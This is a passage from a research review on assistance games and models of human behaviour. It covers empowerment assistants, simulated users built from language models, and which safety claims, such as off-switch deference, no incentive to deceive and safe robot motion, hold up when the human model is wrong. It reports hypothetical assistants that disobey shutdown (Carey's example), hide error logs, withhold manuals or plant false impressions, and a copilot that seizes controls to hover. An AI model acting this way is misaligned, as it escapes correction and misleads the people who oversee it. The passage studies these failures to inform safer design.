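Du and colleagues tested an empowerment assistant as a way to avoid the failures of goal inference. In a gridworld, a simulated person stood in the centre with blocks on all four sides, and the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded if the true goal was one of them, but in only 55% of trials if it wasn't. When it treated every cell as a possible goal, it succeeded in 50%. It typically failed by putting a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, and the two stayed stuck because waiting gave the assistant no further evidence. The empowerment assistant succeeded in every trial, but successful trials took it 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for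 goal inference when the candidates included the true goal.

They also tested a simplified version with 20 people playing the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. A copilot could override the player's controls. It earned reward for landing in the right place but couldn't see where that was. Adding a small bonus for empowerment raised successful landings from 17% to 33%, because the copilot kept the craft slow and stable. When the bonus was too large, the copilot took over the controls and hovered instead of landing. Hovering scored well because it keeps many positions within reach, but this didn't help the player, who wanted to reach only one of them.

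Classical empowerment also doesn't account for human error. A menu of 1,000 options has almost 10 bits of empowerment, but a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 3 would choose the right option only 2% of the time. As Heitzig and Potham point out, an assistant that maximises this measure offers as many options as it can. Leaving β out avoids estimating it wrongly, but amounts to assuming that people choose perfectly among any number of options.

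Myers and colleagues don't need to specify a human policy, because their method learns from samples of the person's behaviour. They prove that long-run empowerment E sets a minimum for the average reward J:

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{E}.$$

The proof assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and that every state is reachable. The result is an average over all those rewards, so it guarantees nothing to a person who wants one particular thing. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them with fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that protected their options would work against what they want.

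Myers and colleagues' measure also assigns no influence to habitual actions. If someone always does the same thing in a given situation, that action carries no information about the future, so the person's measured influence is zero, however much they would benefit from help. In tests with cloned human models in three Overcooked kitchens, the method scored 72, 8.4 and 91, while a method that inferred rewards scored 60, 6 and 39. An assistant that acted at random scored 59, 6 and 69, so reward inference was a weak competitor. Myers and colleagues did not test their method with real people.

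Helping one person can also reduce the influence of others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in randomly generated gridworlds. The bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the gridworlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The simulated people followed fixed policies, so they could not adapt to being blocked. Heitzig and Potham's planner counts everyone's power, so it would register such a loss, but only if it models the bystander correctly. If it overestimates the bystander's β, it also overestimates their power and gives their needs less weight.

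The best evidence from real users comes from the method that plans least. Ellis and colleagues cut off human-written code at a random point and use a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. They train the assistant to write the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, then stop. For example, if the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth, where the programmer probably has a decision to make.

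In a study of 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline (p = 0.015). They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. During training, the assistant learns only from continuations that real people wrote, so it can't find a plan that works only for an imaginary programmer. But the method assumes that predictable text needs no decision, and people can be predictable out of habit. If a programmer always copies the same faulty error check, the language model will give it a high probability, and the assistant will learn to write it for them.

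## Language models as simulated users

Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant learned from code that people had already written, so its training data didn't include programmers' reactions to suggestions. A conversational assistant needs a partner that replies, and many developers now use a second language model as that partner. They give the second model a goal, tell it to act as the user, and let the assistant talk with it over many turns.

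Simulating the user with a language model removes two limits of the older human models. The language model can be given any goal that fits into a few sentences, not just building houses like the simulated Minecraft builder. It can also generate explanations, questions and complaints, rather than only selecting from a designer's list of actions as a Boltzmann-rational model does. It is still unclear whether it pursues goals and communicates as a person would.

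### A hidden task and a separate judge

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in an assistance game in which the actions are messages. The hidden goal comes from a large collection of task descriptions. One language model receives the description and simulates the user, perhaps after extra training on real chats. Another judges from the finished conversation whether the assistant completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the program must pass.

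An assistant that doesn't know the task and earns its reward at the end should have a reason to ask questions. It should also have less reason to deceive, because fooling the simulated user earns nothing if the judge detects that the task failed. This reduced incentive to deceive depends on the judge being hard to fool.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, built a system much like this. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a hidden goal, such as writing a particular article, and talked with an assistant based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To score one reply, the program simulated the next few turns and rated the whole conversation t:

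$$R(t \mid g) \approx S(t, y_g) - \min(\lambda\, n_t,\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}(t).$$

S measures how well the result matches a reference solution y_g for the goal g. The middle term penalizes length, where n_t counts the pieces of text in the conversation and λ sets the penalty for each. The last term is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement.

Simulating later turns of a conversation changes which replies score well. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains the code, with steps the user didn't request, while another starts with questions about the details. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply, but the second scored much higher when two further turns were simulated.

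Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained assistant than with the untrained model, and took 10.4% less time. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given. In a separate test on short questions, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. The penalty for length discourages needless questions, but with a simulated user that never loses patience, training can't fully account for how much those questions frustrate people.

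### Changing only the simulated user

The CollabLLM study used one kind of simulated user, so it couldn't show how much the choice of simulator mattered. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, varied only the simulated user. In the simplest version, a language model was instructed to play a person with a given goal. In another, they first fine-tuned the same model on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They trained one assistant with each simulator, using scores from two language models that could see the user's goal. Then 283 people each wrote a text over at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn.

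| Assistant | Judges' score with role-played user | Judges' score with fine-tuned user | Comparisons won against the untrained assistant, with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but real people did not clearly prefer the trained assistant. Suh and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of behaviour the assistant had practised with. As with the self-play cooks in Overcooked, a high score with the training partner was a poor predictor of performance with anyone else. The role-played user probably isn't the only cause. The same assistant also gained 12 points with the more realistic user, so the judges may have been rewarding qualities that people don't care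 about.

More realistic role-play helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the assistant trained with the simplest role-played user beat the untrained one in 55% of comparisons. The win rate rose to 61% when the simulated users opened with a real person's first message and had assigned traits, such as impatience, and to 68% with the fine-tuned user. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned model raised the win rate to 75%.

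The reason CollabLLM's role-played user worked is less clear. Both studies asked people to write the same three kinds of document, but CollabLLM used a larger assistant, rewarded it partly for matching a reference solution, and had each person rate one assistant instead of comparing two. Any of these could explain the different results, so the evidence doesn't show that role-played users are useless for training.

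A simulated user fine-tuned on WildChat may miss some reactions to a new assistant, because the data came from people talking to older OpenAI models. Suh and colleagues checked this with a second simulated user, fine-tuned on conversations with other models from a later period, and the ranking held. Fine-tuned users can also stray from their task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces a fine-tuned model meant to fix this, but real conversations still score 28.2% higher on naturalness and 8.0% higher on how much of the task the user covers.

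### Simulated customers and real ones

Several comparisons of simulated users with people use τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

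The simulated customers made the assistant's job easier. A person might start by saying they need help with a return, while a simulated customer often gives a full name, email address and order number. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of turns, compared with 15% for people. When something went wrong, simulated customers tended to suggest another approach, while people were more likely to blame the assistant.

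These differences don't always distort the success rate. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates with each simulated customer to those with people. The average gap was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. Yet GPT-4o's communication style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people, compared with 87.4 between groups of people. A poor imitation of a customer can therefore still be good enough for estimating a success rate, but it is riskier for training, because the assistant adapts to the way its partner talks.

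More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Instructions did not easily fix the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues told one model to imitate the human habits they had found, it imitated some of them better, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models fine-tuned for simulation or human-like behaviour did no better on these tasks, apparently because they struggled to follow the complicated instructions. Records of real chats seem to help most when the simulated user has only a loose goal.

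Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as customers in 18 of the shop tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times in five.

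Part of the first gap comes from the choice of tasks. An assistant that completes a task 30% of the time will fail it five times in a row about 17% of the time, so tasks chosen because the assistant failed them five times should look easier when tried again, whoever plays the customer. Across all six levels, success averaged 50% in simulation and 45.2% with Americans, a much smaller difference.

The differences between groups of people don't have this problem. The assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Testing with a single simulated customer gives one success rate for everybody, which hides these differences.

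Simulated customers also make fewer mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of 45 failed conversations with simulated customers. The figure for real customers may be lower than 62.2%, because participants in both studies were acting out written instructions, and people are less likely to forget what they want when the request is their own.

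A simulated customer that acts out instructions also has a fixed goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the standard τ-bench customer ends the conversation only when it has reached its goal. It can't decide that the refund isn't worth the trouble, or that it would rather keep the shoes. Unlike an RL-trained stand-in that ignores the history, this customer responds to what the assistant has just said, but its goal is just as fixed. Suh and colleagues also found that as conversations grew longer, assistants' scores stayed about level with a role-played user but fell with the fine-tuned one, whose later messages were harder to handle.

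### Too rational and too well informed

A simulated user also has to make plausible decisions. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. They compared language models' predictions with people's recorded choices and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payout. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule's choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule's choices and only 0.61 with people's. Its predictions were closer to people's choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would do.

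In the Boltzmann model, this corresponds to a β that is far too high. When GPT-4o answered without step-by-step reasoning, the excess rationality disappeared, but its forecasts didn't improve, and its correlation with people fell to 0.48.

Liu and colleagues also had the models infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that other people are rational. A simulated user can therefore convince the people who check it and still make different choices than they would. If the assistant and the simulated user are both language models, they may share the assumption that people are rational, and testing one against the other won't reveal it.

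These were 2024 models, and later ones have changed unevenly. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models on a broad set of economic and financial decisions and found that more advanced models answered more like people when the task was about preferences, but often gave the rational answer when it was about beliefs. Models also differ in how consistently they choose. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that two models chose almost deterministically in a gambling task, while people and the other models were less consistent.

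A language model playing a confused pupil still has the answers stored in its weights. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) lists studies in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people, and simulated searchers and pupils showed too much knowledge. More encouragingly, it also cites Kirk and colleagues, who found similar effects in real participants and their simulated twins. So a simulation may predict how much a change in the assistant will affect real users, even if the simulated users are too competent on average.

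### Centaur

If ordinary language models are too rational, an obvious remedy is to train one on human decisions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and fine-tuned a Llama model to predict each choice. They presented the resulting model, Centaur, as able to predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

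There is strong evidence that Centaur can predict people's choices. Binz and colleagues tested it on participants whose data it had not been trained on and scored it by cross-entropy, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their simulated builders. Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama model scored 0.58, which means that Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% before fine-tuning.

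But the model was given the person's real earlier choices before each of these predictions. Someone might pick one slot machine for 55 rounds, notice that it has stopped paying, and pick the other for the remaining 45. A rule that always repeats the previous choice would predict 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but it would never switch machines if it played the game based on its own earlier choices.

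Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur has a milder form of this problem. They tested it on a game with two machines whose chances of giving a reward, 80% and 20%, swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that had started out better until the end. The original Llama model, though worse at predicting people's choices, switched more convincingly. In a second game, Centaur didn't reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it stuck with outdated rules more often than people do.

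The first of these results is the weakest evidence against Centaur because it compared Centaur with a simulated value learner, and real people's choices also depend on memory and habit. The other two used human data. In Centaur's favour, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices can carry over to people, based on a test against ten human experiments. That test measured how often people choose each option in a pair, which doesn't require the simulation to adapt over a session.

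Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that behavioural tests alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur takes no part in the experiments and only predicts how a story about them continues. An assistant's designer can mostly ignore this objection, since a simulated user only has to behave like a person. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is favourable and describes Centaur's data as often hard to tell from human data, but even it recommends that developers keep checking such models against new people.

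The gap between predicting and simulating people matters more, because an assistant needs to do both. It can predict a real person's next move from everything they have done so far, and Centaur does well under those conditions. But to plan ten moves ahead or practise with a simulated partner, the assistant has to feed the model's own choices back into it as input. Small errors then build up, as they did for the cloned Minecraft builders, and a model that tends to repeat earlier choices can end up simulating a person who never changes their mind.

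## Which safety claims depend on the human model

Every human model, from the Boltzmann formula to a fine-tuned language model, will be wrong about some people. Researchers have claimed that assistants will let people switch them off, have no reason to deceive them, eventually learn what the person wants, and can move around people without hitting them. These claims depend on the human model in different ways, so an error in the model can invalidate one without affecting another.

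### Letting people switch it off

An assistant with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that uncertainty about what the person wants can outweigh this reason. In their game, the assistant is considering one action. The person knows its value to them, U, but the assistant has only a belief about U. It has three options:

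- act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person either allows it or switches the assistant off.

If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, then the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

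A person with perfect judgment allows an action only if it is good for them, so waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.9. If the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, waiting is worth

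$$0.9(1-e) - 0.2e = 0.9 - 1.1e,$$

so the assistant stops waiting once it believes that e is above 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.18.

An assistant that overrates people's judgement therefore defers to them more. If someone errs 30% of the time and the assistant assumes 5%, it waits, expecting a value of 0.845 but getting 0.57. The person loses some value but keeps control. If the person errs 5% of the time and the assistant assumes 30%, it acts without asking, and the person loses both value and control. Liu and colleagues found that language models predict people to be more rational than they are, which would be the safer error here.

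Waiting for approval doesn't protect people who approve every request out of habit. In this example, such a person is wrong only 10% of the time, well below the threshold. If the assistant assumes that these errors are spread evenly over good and bad actions, it expects 0.79 from waiting, but it gets 0.7 and every bad action goes ahead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a belief about U that follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

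$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the person overrules the assistant's own best guess. The second term is what the assistant would lose if something random, such as lightning, overruled it equally often. If approval doesn't depend on U at all, the first term is zero and waiting never helps. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

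The incentive to wait also shrinks as the assistant becomes surer of itself. If the action is bad with probability p instead of 0.1, the assistant waits only while it believes that

$$e < \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

At p = 0.01 this limit is about 2%. The off-switch papers are theoretical, so evidence about e has to come from other work. In the WorldJen benchmark, the one person who judged the same pairs of videos twice contradicted themselves about 10% of the time, which would fit an error rate of about 5% per judgement. An assistant that knew this error rate would wait at p = 0.1 but not at p = 0.01. A wrong human model can push p far lower. After seeing ten habitual trips to a cupboard, an assistant favoured the wrong goal by 22,000 to 1. An assistant that sure of an action would not wait for anyone it expected to err more than once in 11,000 judgements.

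*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes other assumptions of the game. If there are 100 rounds and the person responds to a bad proposal by telling the assistant to shut down, the assistant does better to stay on and propose something else. Adding a "wait" button fixes this, since the person can then reject one proposal without ending the game. Longer plans are harder to judge, so e probably rises with a plan's length. Splitting a plan into small steps makes each one easier to judge but requires constant questions, which take up the person's time. In the example above, if the time a question takes is worth more than 0.2, the question isn't worth asking even if the person is a perfect judge.

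The assistant may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe someone who wants to delete files and knows which of two versions of an operating system they have. The assistant knows only whether its code suits the old version or the new one. The payoffs for running the code are:

| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
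|---|---|---|
| Person has old version | +3 | −5 |
| Person has new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a rational person refuses when they have the old version and agrees when they have the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. The assistant therefore sometimes does better by not asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is still optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person knows. In cases between that one and the one where the assistant knows everything the person does, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

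*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. Two of these conditions concern people: the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed, and the agent knows everything the person has observed.

### Carey's objection

All these results assume that the assistant's beliefs follow correctly from a correct model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where this assumption fails. An assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake flips a sign, so the assistant believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ and prefers it for either value of θ, whatever the person orders. In half of those cases θ is 1, and the risky action loses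 50 points. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points the pair can earn at best.

Carey's assistant disobeys a shutdown command even though it assumes that people choose the best action more than 99% of the time. None of the goals it considers makes shutting down the best choice, so it treats the command as one of the person's rare mistakes. Overestimating how often people choose the best action makes an assistant more obedient only if one of the goals it considers would explain the command.

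Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command restores an average of 0.9, because the person can order the safe action and shut the assistant down if it disobeys. But a faulty assistant may avoid the situations where the command works. Compensating it for the reward it loses by shutting down isn't reliable either, since even a tiny gain from avoiding the button is enough to change its choice. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and an assistant with no incentive to remove it.

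One answer is to choose approximations that favour obedience. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistant that adopts the single reward function that makes the person's orders so far most probable. Unlike the theoretically optimal assistant, it acts the same way even if it assumes the wrong level of rationality. It disobeys too often if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant features. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features rather than too few. Such an assistant should nearly always obey a person's first order, so a plan to disobey it is a sign that the model is missing something.

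They also propose that an assistant obey for a fixed period, check whether its model predicts the person's orders, and keep obeying if it doesn't. Carey's counterexample is an assistant that can't tell a better action from a worse one. It predicts every order correctly, passes the check and then always carries out the worse action. The kettle habit was similarly hard to detect because the predictions were good although the interpretation was wrong.

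In the comments on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, one of its two authors replies that any method can fail if engineers implement it wrongly, and that the inventors of the framework never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. The same author would rather have an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain than one that asks before every minor action, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated, but Carey's objection casts doubt on that calibration.

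Other proposals aim for deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty about goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) bases deference on explicit safety objectives. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by Christiano that deference could become stable if training rewards it and penalises avoiding shutdown. Both approaches rely less on the theory of the off-switch game, but developers still have to show that the resulting assistant defers to real people.

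The theorem still holds. An assistant will wait for the person's answer if it considers the true goal possible, remains uncertain enough about the goal, and expects the answer to improve on its own guess. Inferring goals with a wrong human model can undermine all three conditions.

### Having no reason to deceive

Training on human feedback can reward a model for appearing to perform well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a program carries out tasks in a terminal and a person judges the results from a log. If the person rarely suspects that errors have been hidden, training favours hiding the error messages. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove such incentives because the assistant's score depends on the person's true reward rather than their approval.

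*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that supports this. An assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. It can turn on a log first. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. With a log, they run it only after a successful installation, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on the log, even though this reveals its own failures.

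But an assistant that shares the person's reward can still gain by withholding information. In another example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who reads the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and gets an average reward of 3.93. With the manual, they compare 1 with 0 half the time, and they often get that easy choice wrong because the difference in value is small. Their average reward is then 3.86, so the assistant hides the manual.

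This incentive comes entirely from the Boltzmann formula, which makes errors more common when the difference in value is small. If the person picked the wrong setting 5% of the time regardless of the difference in value, they would earn 3.8 with either document. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β there is some game in which the best assistant withholds information in this way, even though neither player has private information. An assistant that uses this human model would hide facts from people whose errors don't follow the formula and who gain nothing from the omission.

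A wrong human model can also reverse the example with the log. Suppose the assistant believes that the person misreads the log at rate e, running the experiment after failures and skipping it after successes. Switching on the log is then worth

$$0.5(1-e) - e = 0.5 - 1.5e,$$

so an assistant that believes e is above one third leaves it off. If the person would in fact have read every message correctly, they lose 0.5 on average, and they never see the failures that would have shown them how often installations go wrong.

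An assistant may show a person something false to learn what they want. Emmons and colleagues describe a person choosing between two computers built around ordinary processors. The assistant needs to know whether the person would prefer one with graphics processors, so it makes one of the two look as if it has them. This is useful because the person picks whichever computer looks best. They prove that the assistant doesn't need to do this if it and the person can send each other messages, but add that in practice messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

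They call all this "interference" rather than deception, since people who know the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. For example, someone who knows that the assistant removes incompatible software from a list learns something from the shorter list. But users rarely know an assistant's policy, and in Naito and Shirado's experiments many people acted on mistaken ideas about an AI even after seeing it make wrong predictions. The claim therefore holds only in part. A shared reward gives the assistant nothing for the person's approval in itself, but the assistant still gains from a false belief whenever its human model predicts that the belief will lead to better choices, as when Heitzig and Potham's planner misled the two cooks.

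### Converging on what the person wants

An assistant might start with a poor idea of the person and improve with experience. The guarantee by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, that a person and an assistant can approach about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, is stated in terms of assistance regret:

$$R_T = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \tfrac{1}{e} \approx 0.63.$$

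Here e is about 2.718, θ_t is what the person wants in round t, and r_t is the reward the person and the assistant earn in that round. The regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree in advance on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

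The assistant in this proof has no human model. It keeps a separate learning program for each action the person can take, and each program learns by trial which response earns the most reward. The person does the difficult planning. Before each round, they use everything they have wanted so far to compute a good policy for both players, then follow their half of it. They must also change plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The theorem still depends on a strong assumption about people, and the bandit players and Overcooked cooks in earlier studies did not behave this way.

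The assistant must also see the reward after every round. It never saw the reward in Chan and colleagues' bandit game. Asking people for ratings doesn't solve this problem if they use praise to send a message, as the dog trainers did in Ho and colleagues' study.

The guarantee allows the person's wants to change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why with a game in which the assistant has to guess the person's goal from a signal. With ten possible goals and nine signals, some fixed pair of policies would succeed in at least 90% of rounds. An adversary who chooses each goal after studying the earlier rounds can limit the learning pair to 50%, which is less than 63% of that rate (about 57%). This is a worst case, because real preferences don't change in order to defeat an assistant, but the guarantee still doesn't cover recommenders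 or other assistants that influence what people want.

The part of the proof about the assistant still holds when the person doesn't fit the model. Whatever sequence of actions the person takes, the assistant's learning programs eventually do almost as well as the best fixed set of responses to those actions. If someone reaches for the kettle out of habit, fetching the tea loses 0.5 on average, so the assistant learns to stop fetching it, without finding out why the person reaches. This comparison treats the person's actions as given, so it leaves out how the person might have reacted to different help.

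Milli and colleagues prove that if an assistant's estimate of a person's goal converges on the truth, the assistant eventually follows only the orders that are best for that person. If its human model is wrong, the estimate can converge on a different goal, and the assistant will then confidently refuse good orders.

### Moving safely around people

A robot that shares a room with people has to predict where they will go, but it doesn't need to infer why. A habit that would mislead an assistant about someone's goal is harmless here if it makes the person's movements easy to predict.

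A robot would be safest if it avoided everywhere a person could reach, but this often leaves it with nowhere to go. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses as its main example a small drone flying within a square 3.66 metres wide while a person walks at about 1 metre per second. To be safe wherever the person walks in the next three seconds, the drone would have to stay 3 metres away.

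Fisac and colleagues instead use a Boltzmann model of someone walking to a known destination, and treat β as a measure of how much the robot can trust this model. The robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities after every observed movement. For example, suppose it assigns 95% to a high β, under which a sideways step has a 2% chance, and 5% to a low β, under which the chance is 25%. One sideways step lowers the probability of the high β to about 60%, and a second lowers it to 11%. The robot then predicts a much wider range of positions and keeps further away from the person. Older observations gradually count for less, so confidence in the model can recover.

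The planner rejects any position where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%. To allow for wind and other disturbances, it also checks a margin around each position, large enough to contain the drone's worst possible deviation from its path.

The tests used 48 recorded walks from 16 people, and a simulated drone flew around the recordings. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the version that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. Versions with a fixed high or low β came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. When people headed for an unknown destination, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

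The 1% figure is less strict than it looks because the planner uses the highest risk at any single moment as its estimate for the whole flight. A plan with ten moments of independent 0.9% risk would pass, even though its total risk would be 8.6%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic, but argue that the drone constantly replans, so it can change course before a growing risk leads to a collision.

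A low β also makes the predictions random, which doesn't prepare the drone for every possible path. If a walker on a grid chooses among four directions completely at random at each step, the chance of five steps straight towards a particular spot is 1 in 1,024, well below the threshold. Yet a person with an unknown destination might well walk straight there. The drone stays safe mainly by observing each step and replanning, which works only if it can react in time.

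Fisac and colleagues also assume that people don't react to the robot. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. Its robot estimates how rational the person is and how the person and robot influence each other, then uses these estimates to narrow the range of human movements that its safety check has to cover. On recorded traffic, the check was less cautious than traditional methods. This kind of guarantee covers only movements within the narrowed range.

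Of the four claims, this one holds up best when the human model is wrong, because the robot soon sees the person move differently than it predicted and can respond by keeping its distance. An assistant that misunderstands someone's goal may not get a similar sign that it is wrong.

### What a safety claim should come with

For a claim to carry over from a proof or simulation to real people, developers should report:

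- **The human model.** This includes β or its equivalent, how much of the past the model takes into account, and whether the simulated person learns, changes their preferences or reacts to the assistant. For an off switch, it also includes the assumed error rates for good and bad actions separately, since someone who approves everything can have a low error rate overall.
- **Its error on human data.** The KL divergence that Hong and colleagues used is one suitable measure. The recordings should include people working with the assistant. Developers should also let the model act on its own for whole episodes, because the cloned Minecraft builders predicted single actions well but built too slowly.
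- **Results with other human models.** Chan and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulated learner, which showed which mistakes did harm. A similar table for safety would include people who act from habit or try to game the assistant, and would give the worst result as well as the average.
- **A study with people that tests the claim itself.** Laidlaw and colleagues' sixteen builders showed that their assistant was helpful, but the study didn't test whether people could stop it or whether it misled them. A claim about an off switch needs participants who have to decide when to press it, including some who have grown used to approving whatever the assistant proposes.
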